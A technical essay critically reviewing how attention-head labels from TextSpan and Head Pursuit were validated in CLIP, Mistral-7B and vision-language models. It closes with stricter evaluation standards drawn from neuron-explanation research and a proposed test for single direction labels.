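Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with 60 labels on each of the 64 late heads of ViT-L, then projected each head's output onto that head's 60 directions. They replaced the rest of the final sum, which comes from the MLPs and the earlier attention layers, with averages. The model classified 72.77% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.25% before the changes.

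The projection probably lowered accuracy by less than this difference. Averaging out the MLPs alone lowers accuracy to 74.12%, so if the losses are additive, the text directions account for at most 1.35 points of the drop. But 60 labels can span nearly all of a head's 64 or so dimensions, so shorter lists are a harder test. Readers usually see five labels per head, and the shortest list that Gandelsman and colleagues tested had ten.

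### Comparing the labels with images

To test the labels, Gandelsman and colleagues found the ImageNet photographs for which a head's output had the highest dot product with a label. They show four photographs for the first label of selected heads. For three random heads, they show three photographs for each of the first ten labels, and report that label and image correspond in most cases. They judged the matches themselves and give no count. They don't mention independent raters or any attempt to match the same photographs with other labels.

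Comparing a label with others matters because the top few photographs from a large collection usually have a lot in common. If the photographs for "Serene winter wonderland" all show snowy forests, then "forest", "cold weather" and "landscape" would fit them just as well. The test can expose a label that is completely wrong, but it is little help in choosing between related ones.

A head's output is a sum over image patches, so one can compute how much each patch contributes along a labelled direction and show the contributions as a heatmap. For the label "An isosceles triangle", the triangular parts of the picture contributed most. The heatmaps have the same limitation as the previous test, because Gandelsman and colleagues chose and judged the examples themselves.

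The researchers also tested how well a text could locate the main object in 4,276 images where people had outlined it. They added up the contributions of all heads at each image patch and compared the sum with a text such as "An image of a dog". The resulting maps correctly assigned 75.21% of pixels to object or background, compared with 70.27% for the best of six earlier methods. This is good evidence that text directions pick out the right part of an image when all the heads are combined, but it doesn't test the label of any individual head.

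Another comparison, by Gandelsman and colleagues, uses no text vectors. They took one image and retrieved the images for which a given head produced the most similar output. In one example, a colour head returned black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned images with two objects. This check on a head label is useful because it doesn't depend on how well CLIP's image and text vectors match. It would be more convincing if people who didn't know the heads' names had sorted the results.

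### Removing location heads from CLIP

On the Waterbirds test, CLIP often relies on the background, so it misclassifies many land birds pictured over water. If the heads labelled as encoding locations carry information about the background, removing them should improve accuracy most on images where the bird and background don't match.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effect of every head they had named "geolocation" or "image-location" with its average. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The table gives the percent accuracy for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, and for all images.

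| Model | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, best random draw | Worst group, location heads removed | All images, unedited | All images, location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 | 84.1 |

In ViT-L, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, compared with 10.0 for the best random draw of heads. The advantage over random heads was much smaller in the other two models, at 5.2 points for ViT-B and 6.3 for ViT-H. Gentile and colleagues reproduced most of the ViT-L gain when they repeated the experiment for their comparison with SITH, with worst-group accuracy rising to 68.0%.

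The worst group makes the result for ViT-H look weaker than it is. The accuracy for each combination of bird and background shows how much a model loses when the background is wrong:

| Model | Loss for water birds, unedited | Loss for water birds, edited | Loss for land birds, unedited | Loss for land birds, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 22.6 | −1.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
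| ViT-H-14 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 10.1 |

The loss, averaged over the two kinds of bird, fell by about half in all three models. ViT-H still has a low worst-group score because it tends to classify birds as "landbird". Even after the edit, it correctly classifies only 62.3% of water birds on water, and removing background information can't correct that.

The pattern across groups also supports the labels, since a general improvement would be spread more evenly. In ViT-L, accuracy rose by 11.6 points for water birds on land and by 25.2 points for land birds on water, but changed by a point or less when bird and background matched. However, results for random heads are given only for the worst group, so it is unclear how much of this pattern would appear if heads were chosen without the labels.

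The control always removes ten heads, but the paper doesn't report how many heads are in the location group or whether the random draws excluded them. If a fifth of the candidate heads concerned locations, a draw of ten would include two on average, and the best of five draws might include more. That could explain part of the ten-point gain from removing random heads in ViT-L. Reporting the best draw instead of the average also favours the control, so the comparison probably understates the value of the labels.

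### Reversing heads in a language model

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues invert the sign of the outputs of the heads selected for a concept, which is a stronger change than removing them. If "red" leads the next-best word by 1 point and a head contributes 0.6 of that, removing the head leaves "red" ahead by 0.4, while inverting it puts "red" behind by 0.2. A word can therefore disappear after inversion even if the model doesn't need the head to produce it.

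For comparison, the researchers also invert random sets of heads. Each set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and shares none with it. They report the median result across ten such sets. In several experiments they also invert the heads with the highest average logit-lens scores for the concept's words.

The first experiment concerned country names in Mistral-7B. The researchers selected heads using training questions from TriviaQA and tested them on separate questions, just over 6% of which had a country as the answer. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Inverting eight of the model's thousand or so heads clearly lowered the score on country questions, while the score on non-country questions fell more gradually as they inverted more heads. Inverting random heads had no significant effect. Inverting heads chosen with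 the logit lens lowered both scores equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but had no special connection with countries.

This is a good test because the other questions show that the model could still answer. Some decline on those questions is expected, because a question about a city or a war may also depend on knowing the country.

### Toxic language and held-out words

The toxicity experiment used two sets of provocative prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). Basile and colleagues counted held-out words and also had a separate model classify Mistral's replies as toxic or not. In the table, 1.00 is the level before any change, and each cell lists the results for 8, 16 and 32 heads, in that order.

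| Measure | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, RTP | 0.83 / 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.79 / 0.71 | 1.02 / 1.00 / 1.13 |
| Toxic replies, TET | 0.83 / 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Held-out words, RTP | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.78 | 1.02 / 1.13 / 1.21 |
| Held-out words, TET | 0.80 / 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.97 / 1.02 |

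When eight heads were inverted on RTP, the classifier found 17% fewer toxic replies, but the number of held-out toxic words did not change. The inversion may have suppressed mainly the words on the selection list, and their absence may explain the classifier's result. Inverting 16 or 32 heads made the held-out words rarer too, so the larger groups seem to affect toxic language more broadly.

Head Pursuit has little advantage over the logit lens on some of these measures. For held-out words on TET, the two methods differ by 0.01 with 16 heads and 0.03 with 32. The random results for RTP contain a misprint, since the median given for held-out words with 16 heads (1.13) lies outside the interquartile range (1.03 to 1.12).

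The experiment does not measure whether the replies still made sense, and a model that produced nonsense would also produce fewer insults. The RTP prompts ask Mistral to complete a text without saying "anything nice", so toxicity could also fall because the model follows instructions less closely. The comparison with random heads rules out these explanations only if inverting random heads does as much general damage as inverting the selected ones. Scoring the replies for fluency and relevance would test both explanations.

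### Image classification

Basile and colleagues repeated the inversions in four models that answer questions about pictures. They used the names of a dataset's classes to select heads, asked the model to reply with exactly one class name, and counted exact matches. The table gives accuracy as a share of the original after inverting 16 heads, first for selected heads and then for random ones. DTD contains images of textures, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs.

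| Dataset | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.26 / 1.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.12 / 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.25 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.01 |
| EuroSAT | 0.64 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.75 |
| RESISC45 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 |
| DTD | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.94 | 0.44 / 0.81 |
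| GTSRB | 0.01 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.92 |

In all 24 cases, the heads selected by Head Pursuit lowered accuracy more than the median random set did, though sometimes only slightly. Heads selected by the logit lens, tested in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, usually lowered it less. With 16 heads, they left MNIST at 0.73 and RESISC45 at 1.03. With 32 heads, the two methods were nearly equal on MNIST (0.12 for Head Pursuit and 0.14 for the logit lens) but still differed greatly on textures (0.58 and 1.02).

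Some of the results are too low for failed recognition alone to explain. MNIST has ten digits, so a model that couldn't recognise them but always answered "3" would be right about a tenth of the time. Gemma3 fell to 0.01 with 16 heads inverted, and LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL both fell to 0.00 with 32. The models must have stopped giving valid answers or started giving wrong ones systematically. Since the inverted heads write the class names, the models may have recognised the digits but been unable to name them.

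Basile and colleagues also selected heads using five keywords that another model wrote for each image, instead of the class names. This only partly solves the problem, because a good keyword for a picture of a 7 is likely to be "seven" or "digit". A better test would pair the same image with a question whose answer is not a class name, such as whether the digit is even.

### Heads shared between tasks

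Related datasets share some of their selected heads, and inverting the heads selected for one can lower accuracy on another. Inverting the 16 heads selected for SVHN, a digit dataset, lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on MNIST, also a digit dataset, to 0.12 of its original level, compared with 0.28 for MNIST's own heads. Inverting the heads for the two satellite and aerial collections left MNIST accuracy at 0.99 or 1.00 of its original level. Inverting the digit heads left EuroSAT accuracy at 0.90 or more, while inverting EuroSAT's own heads lowered it to 0.64.

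In the best-controlled result of the inversion experiments, inverting each group of heads damages the model's performance on that group's own subject and largely spares the other. The researchers chose both groups in the same way, so the comparison doesn't depend on random heads having a similar influence on the model. However, MNIST and SVHN have the same class names, so the heads they share could be specialised in writing digits rather than recognising them in images.

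Accuracy on traffic signs (GTSRB) seems to be easy to disrupt in general, so the results give little support to Basile and colleagues' suggestion that digit heads also recognise numbers on signs. Digit heads lowered accuracy to 0.53 or 0.40, but the heads for satellite and aerial images also lowered it, to 0.61 and 0.67, and those for textures lowered it to 0.72. With 32 heads, those selected for RESISC45 lowered it to 0.17, almost as far as those selected for SVHN (0.16).

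### Removing and adding words in captions

For captions, the researchers used photographs from Flickr30k and lists of colour, sentiment and quantity words. They inverted the selected heads to remove a concept or multiplied their outputs by five to strengthen it. They counted that concept's keywords and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores a caption by comparing its phrases with those in human-written captions. The table shows results for 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Each cell gives the keyword count and, in brackets, the CIDEr score, both relative to the unedited model.

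| Concept and change | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, inverted | 0.18 (0.91) | 0.76 (0.92) | 1.15 (0.99) |
| Sentiments, inverted | 0.10 (0.98) | 1.23 (0.98) | 1.32 (0.99) |
| Quantity, inverted | 0.10 (0.83) | 1.08 (0.96) | 1.03 (0.99) |
| Colours, times five | 1.39 (0.92) | 1.27 (0.92) | 1.02 (0.96) |
| Sentiments, times five | 4.97 (0.90) | 1.13 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.97) |
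| Quantity, times five | 1.50 (0.93) | 1.00 (0.90) | 0.96 (0.93) |

Inverting the selected heads removed most of the keywords and left the captions largely intact. Some loss of CIDEr is unavoidable, because the human captions used for comparison also mention colours and numbers. Head Pursuit is clearly better than the logit lens in this test, as the heads selected with the logit lens hardly affected sentiment or quantity words in the intended way.

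The sentiment figures seem to be based on very few words. The ratios for selected heads in this model (0.03, 0.10, 4.13, 4.57 and 4.97 across all settings) are all multiples of 1/30 after rounding, which suggests that the unedited captions contained only about 30 sentiment words and that inversion reduced them to three. The ratios for LLaVA-NeXT-13B are multiples of 1/16, so its 7.62-fold increase is probably a rise from 16 words to 122. The effects are still far larger than those of random heads, but the counts are too small for the exact ratios to mean much.

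Inverting the top eight quantity heads lowered the count only to 0.84, but inverting the top 16 lowered it to 0.10. The heads ranked ninth to sixteenth must therefore have contributed a great deal, alone or together with the top eight. Lower-ranked heads can matter this much because the ranking ignores how much a head writes in total.

The captions provide some evidence beyond the keywords. Inverting the quantity heads changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check", and turned a caption about two women and their dogs into one about a woman and a dog. Plural nouns such as "dogs" were probably not on the keyword list, so these heads appear to influence grammatical number as well as number words. The new captions are also wrong about the pictures. Strengthening the same heads gave the check a value of ten thousand dollars, which added detail about quantity without making the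 description more accurate. The researchers chose these examples, and a count of singular and plural nouns in all captions would show how typical they are.

In Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, Basile and colleagues found that eight heads usually worked better than 16 or 32, which they attribute to these models having fewer heads. Gemma3's results with 32 heads show why a keyword count should be paired with a measure of caption quality, such as CIDEr. Inverting random heads lowered the count of colour words to 0.27, but it also broke the captions, and CIDEr fell to 0.25. Inverting the selected heads did less damage, with a CIDEr of 0.68, but left the count of colour words at 1.06.

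The researchers report only settings in which the selected heads left CIDEr above 0.5, which excludes four of the 18 combinations of concept and group size for Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They state this rule openly, but the published results for these two models therefore omit the cases in which the method failed most clearly.

### What changing a whole head leaves open

These interventions act on whole heads or groups of heads, so they don't test the label of a single direction. Inverting head L18.H27 of Mistral-7B would reverse its contributions on COVID, the Soviet Union and American presidents all at once. If the model then mentioned Obama less often, that would fit the direction label "Obama", but it would fit "president" or "American politics" equally well. The Waterbirds experiment supports the name "location" for a group of heads but doesn't test labels such as "Photo taken in Seoul,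 South Korea".

There is also some circularity in the inversion tests. If a head writes h, inverting it changes the score of token t through the direct effect by

change = −2⟨h, u_t⟩

apart from the model's final normalisation, where u_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Head Pursuit selects heads whose output lies largely along the rows for the concept's words. When such a head promotes colour words, inverting it must lower their scores. A fall in the listed words therefore confirms mainly that the selected heads promote them, which the pursuit alone doesn't reveal because it ignores signs.

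The most important evidence for a label is the effect on words outside the list and what stays the same. In *Head Pursuit*, only the toxicity experiment uses held-out words, and only the captioning experiment measures the quality of the text. A single experiment could easily do both by selecting heads with half of the colour words and counting the other half in the captions. Even held-out words aren't fully independent of the list, since related words tend to have similar rows. In the earlier example, lowering the score of "red" would lower that of "crimson" almost as much. Words that imply a colour without naming one, such as "blond" or "sunburnt", would be a stricter test.

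Random heads match the selected ones in number and layer but not in the size of their output. Inverting a head moves the residual stream by twice the length of the vector it writes. If the selected heads happen to write longer vectors, inverting them would change the model's behaviour more, whatever their labels. Selection by share of variance doesn't directly favour such heads, but the published results don't include output sizes, so it is unclear how much this matters. Matching the random heads by output length as well would remove the doubt. Another option is to compare against heads selected for a different concept, for instance by checking whether inverting the colour heads also removes number words. The classification results include comparisons of this kind, but the captioning results cover only the intended concept.

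### Stricter standards from work on neurons

Researchers who label single neurons have developed more demanding tests. Feldhus and Kopf divide the field's tests into five kinds: predicting activations from a description, checking which inputs activate a component, checking its effect on outputs, comparing a description with a known correct one, and asking people. They consider tests of causal effects the most rigorous and note that most automated measures are still only correlational. Head Pursuit's interventions are a strength by this standard, but neither method systematically checks which inputs activate a component.

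In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8 on the original quality measure. For each explanation, they collected sentences containing words that it covers and sentences containing words that activate the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words that the neurons responded to. For example, one neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday.

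The original measure had missed these errors because it used only ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but a random sample will hardly ever contain "2001", so the explanation can still receive a perfect score. Checking a TextSpan label against only the top photographs can miss the same kind of error.

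Huang and colleagues also tested causal effects. They gave the model a task such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and replaced one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt names a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect, even for the explanations with the highest scores. This shows that a plausible explanation with a high score can describe something the model doesn't use. Head labels would not necessarily fail too, since a head writes a whole vector and the inversion experiments did change the models' behaviour.

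*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) brings 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two tests of the measures they use. A score should fall if a concept's labels leave out true examples (the Missing Labels Test) or include false ones (the Extra Labels Test). Many common measures fail, including those that use only the strongest inputs or a mixture of strongest and random ones. So does the AUC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it.

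The AUC can mislead when a label is too narrow. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show snow, a head's output is highest for exactly those 100, and half of them show snowmen. The label "snow" has an AUC of 1. If the snowmen are spread evenly among the snowy pictures, the label "snowman" still has an AUC of 0.997, because only 50 of the 9,950 other photographs have outputs in the same range. The F1 score, which counts both false positives and false negatives, separates the labels clearly. It is 1 for "snow" but 0.67 for "snowman", which covers only half of the photographs to which the head responds.

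### A test for one direction label

One label worth testing against these standards is "Posed shot", the fifth label of CLIP's seasons head (L22.H7), because it could describe a real second function of the head or be a chance match.

1. State which direction the label describes. For a TextSpan label after the first, this is the remainder that the algorithm matched, not the full sentence vector. State also which end of the direction should mean "posed", and list some rival labels, such as "portrait" and "indoors".
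2. Ask people who don't know the label to mark photographs for each of these properties. The photographs should cover the whole range of the head's output along the direction. They should include near misses such as candid pictures of people, and each season should appear equally often among posed and unposed pictures.
3. Measure how many posed photographs score highly and how many high-scoring photographs are posed. The label should do better than its rivals on a measure that counts both kinds of error.
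4. Change the head's output along this direction alone and see which of the model's decisions change.

For the last step, one can replace the value along the direction with its value for another photograph:

c_new = c_base + (⟨c_source, r⟩ − ⟨c_base, r⟩) · r

Here r is the direction scaled to length one, c_base is the head's output for the photograph under test, and c_source is its output for the other photograph. This intervention uses only values along r that the model produces, unlike multiplying a head's output by minus one or five.

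Unlike explained variance, the swap can separate near-synonyms. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "crimson" is (0.96, 0.28) and "round" is (0, 1), and the output is (−3, 1) for a round blue object and (3, 1) for a round red one. Replacing the first output's value along "red" with the second's gives (3, 1), which changes the colour but not the shape. The same swap along "crimson" gives (2.53, 2.61), which also moves the output towards "round". If "red" is the right label, only the swap along "red" leaves decisions about shape unchanged.

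In CLIP, the test should use the marks people gave the photographs, not the score for the text "Posed shot". Using that score would be circular, because moving an output along a text direction raises that text's score by an amount that depends only on the vectors, whatever the direction means. One could have CLIP sort the photographs into posed and candid, average out the labelled direction, and see whether accuracy falls. The controls would be other directions in the same head with the same variance, which makes the size of the change equal by design. Random heads can't guarantee this. If the label is right, accuracy should fall more than it does for the control directions, and accuracy on an unrelated task should hardly change.

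For a language model, the test could use questions whose answers are months. One would take the head's value along the "December" direction from a question about Christmas and insert it while the model answers a question about a July holiday. The model could answer with the month's number, so that a successful swap changes the answer from 7 to 12 and the test doesn't just count the word "December". A single direction will often have a small effect, so one should also swap the head's entire output for comparison. If swapping the whole head changes the answer for 20% of the question pairs and swapping the single direction changes it for 15%, the direction accounts for most of the head's effect. If swapping the whole head changes nothing, the label can't be evaluated with this test, because the model doesn't depend on that head for the task.
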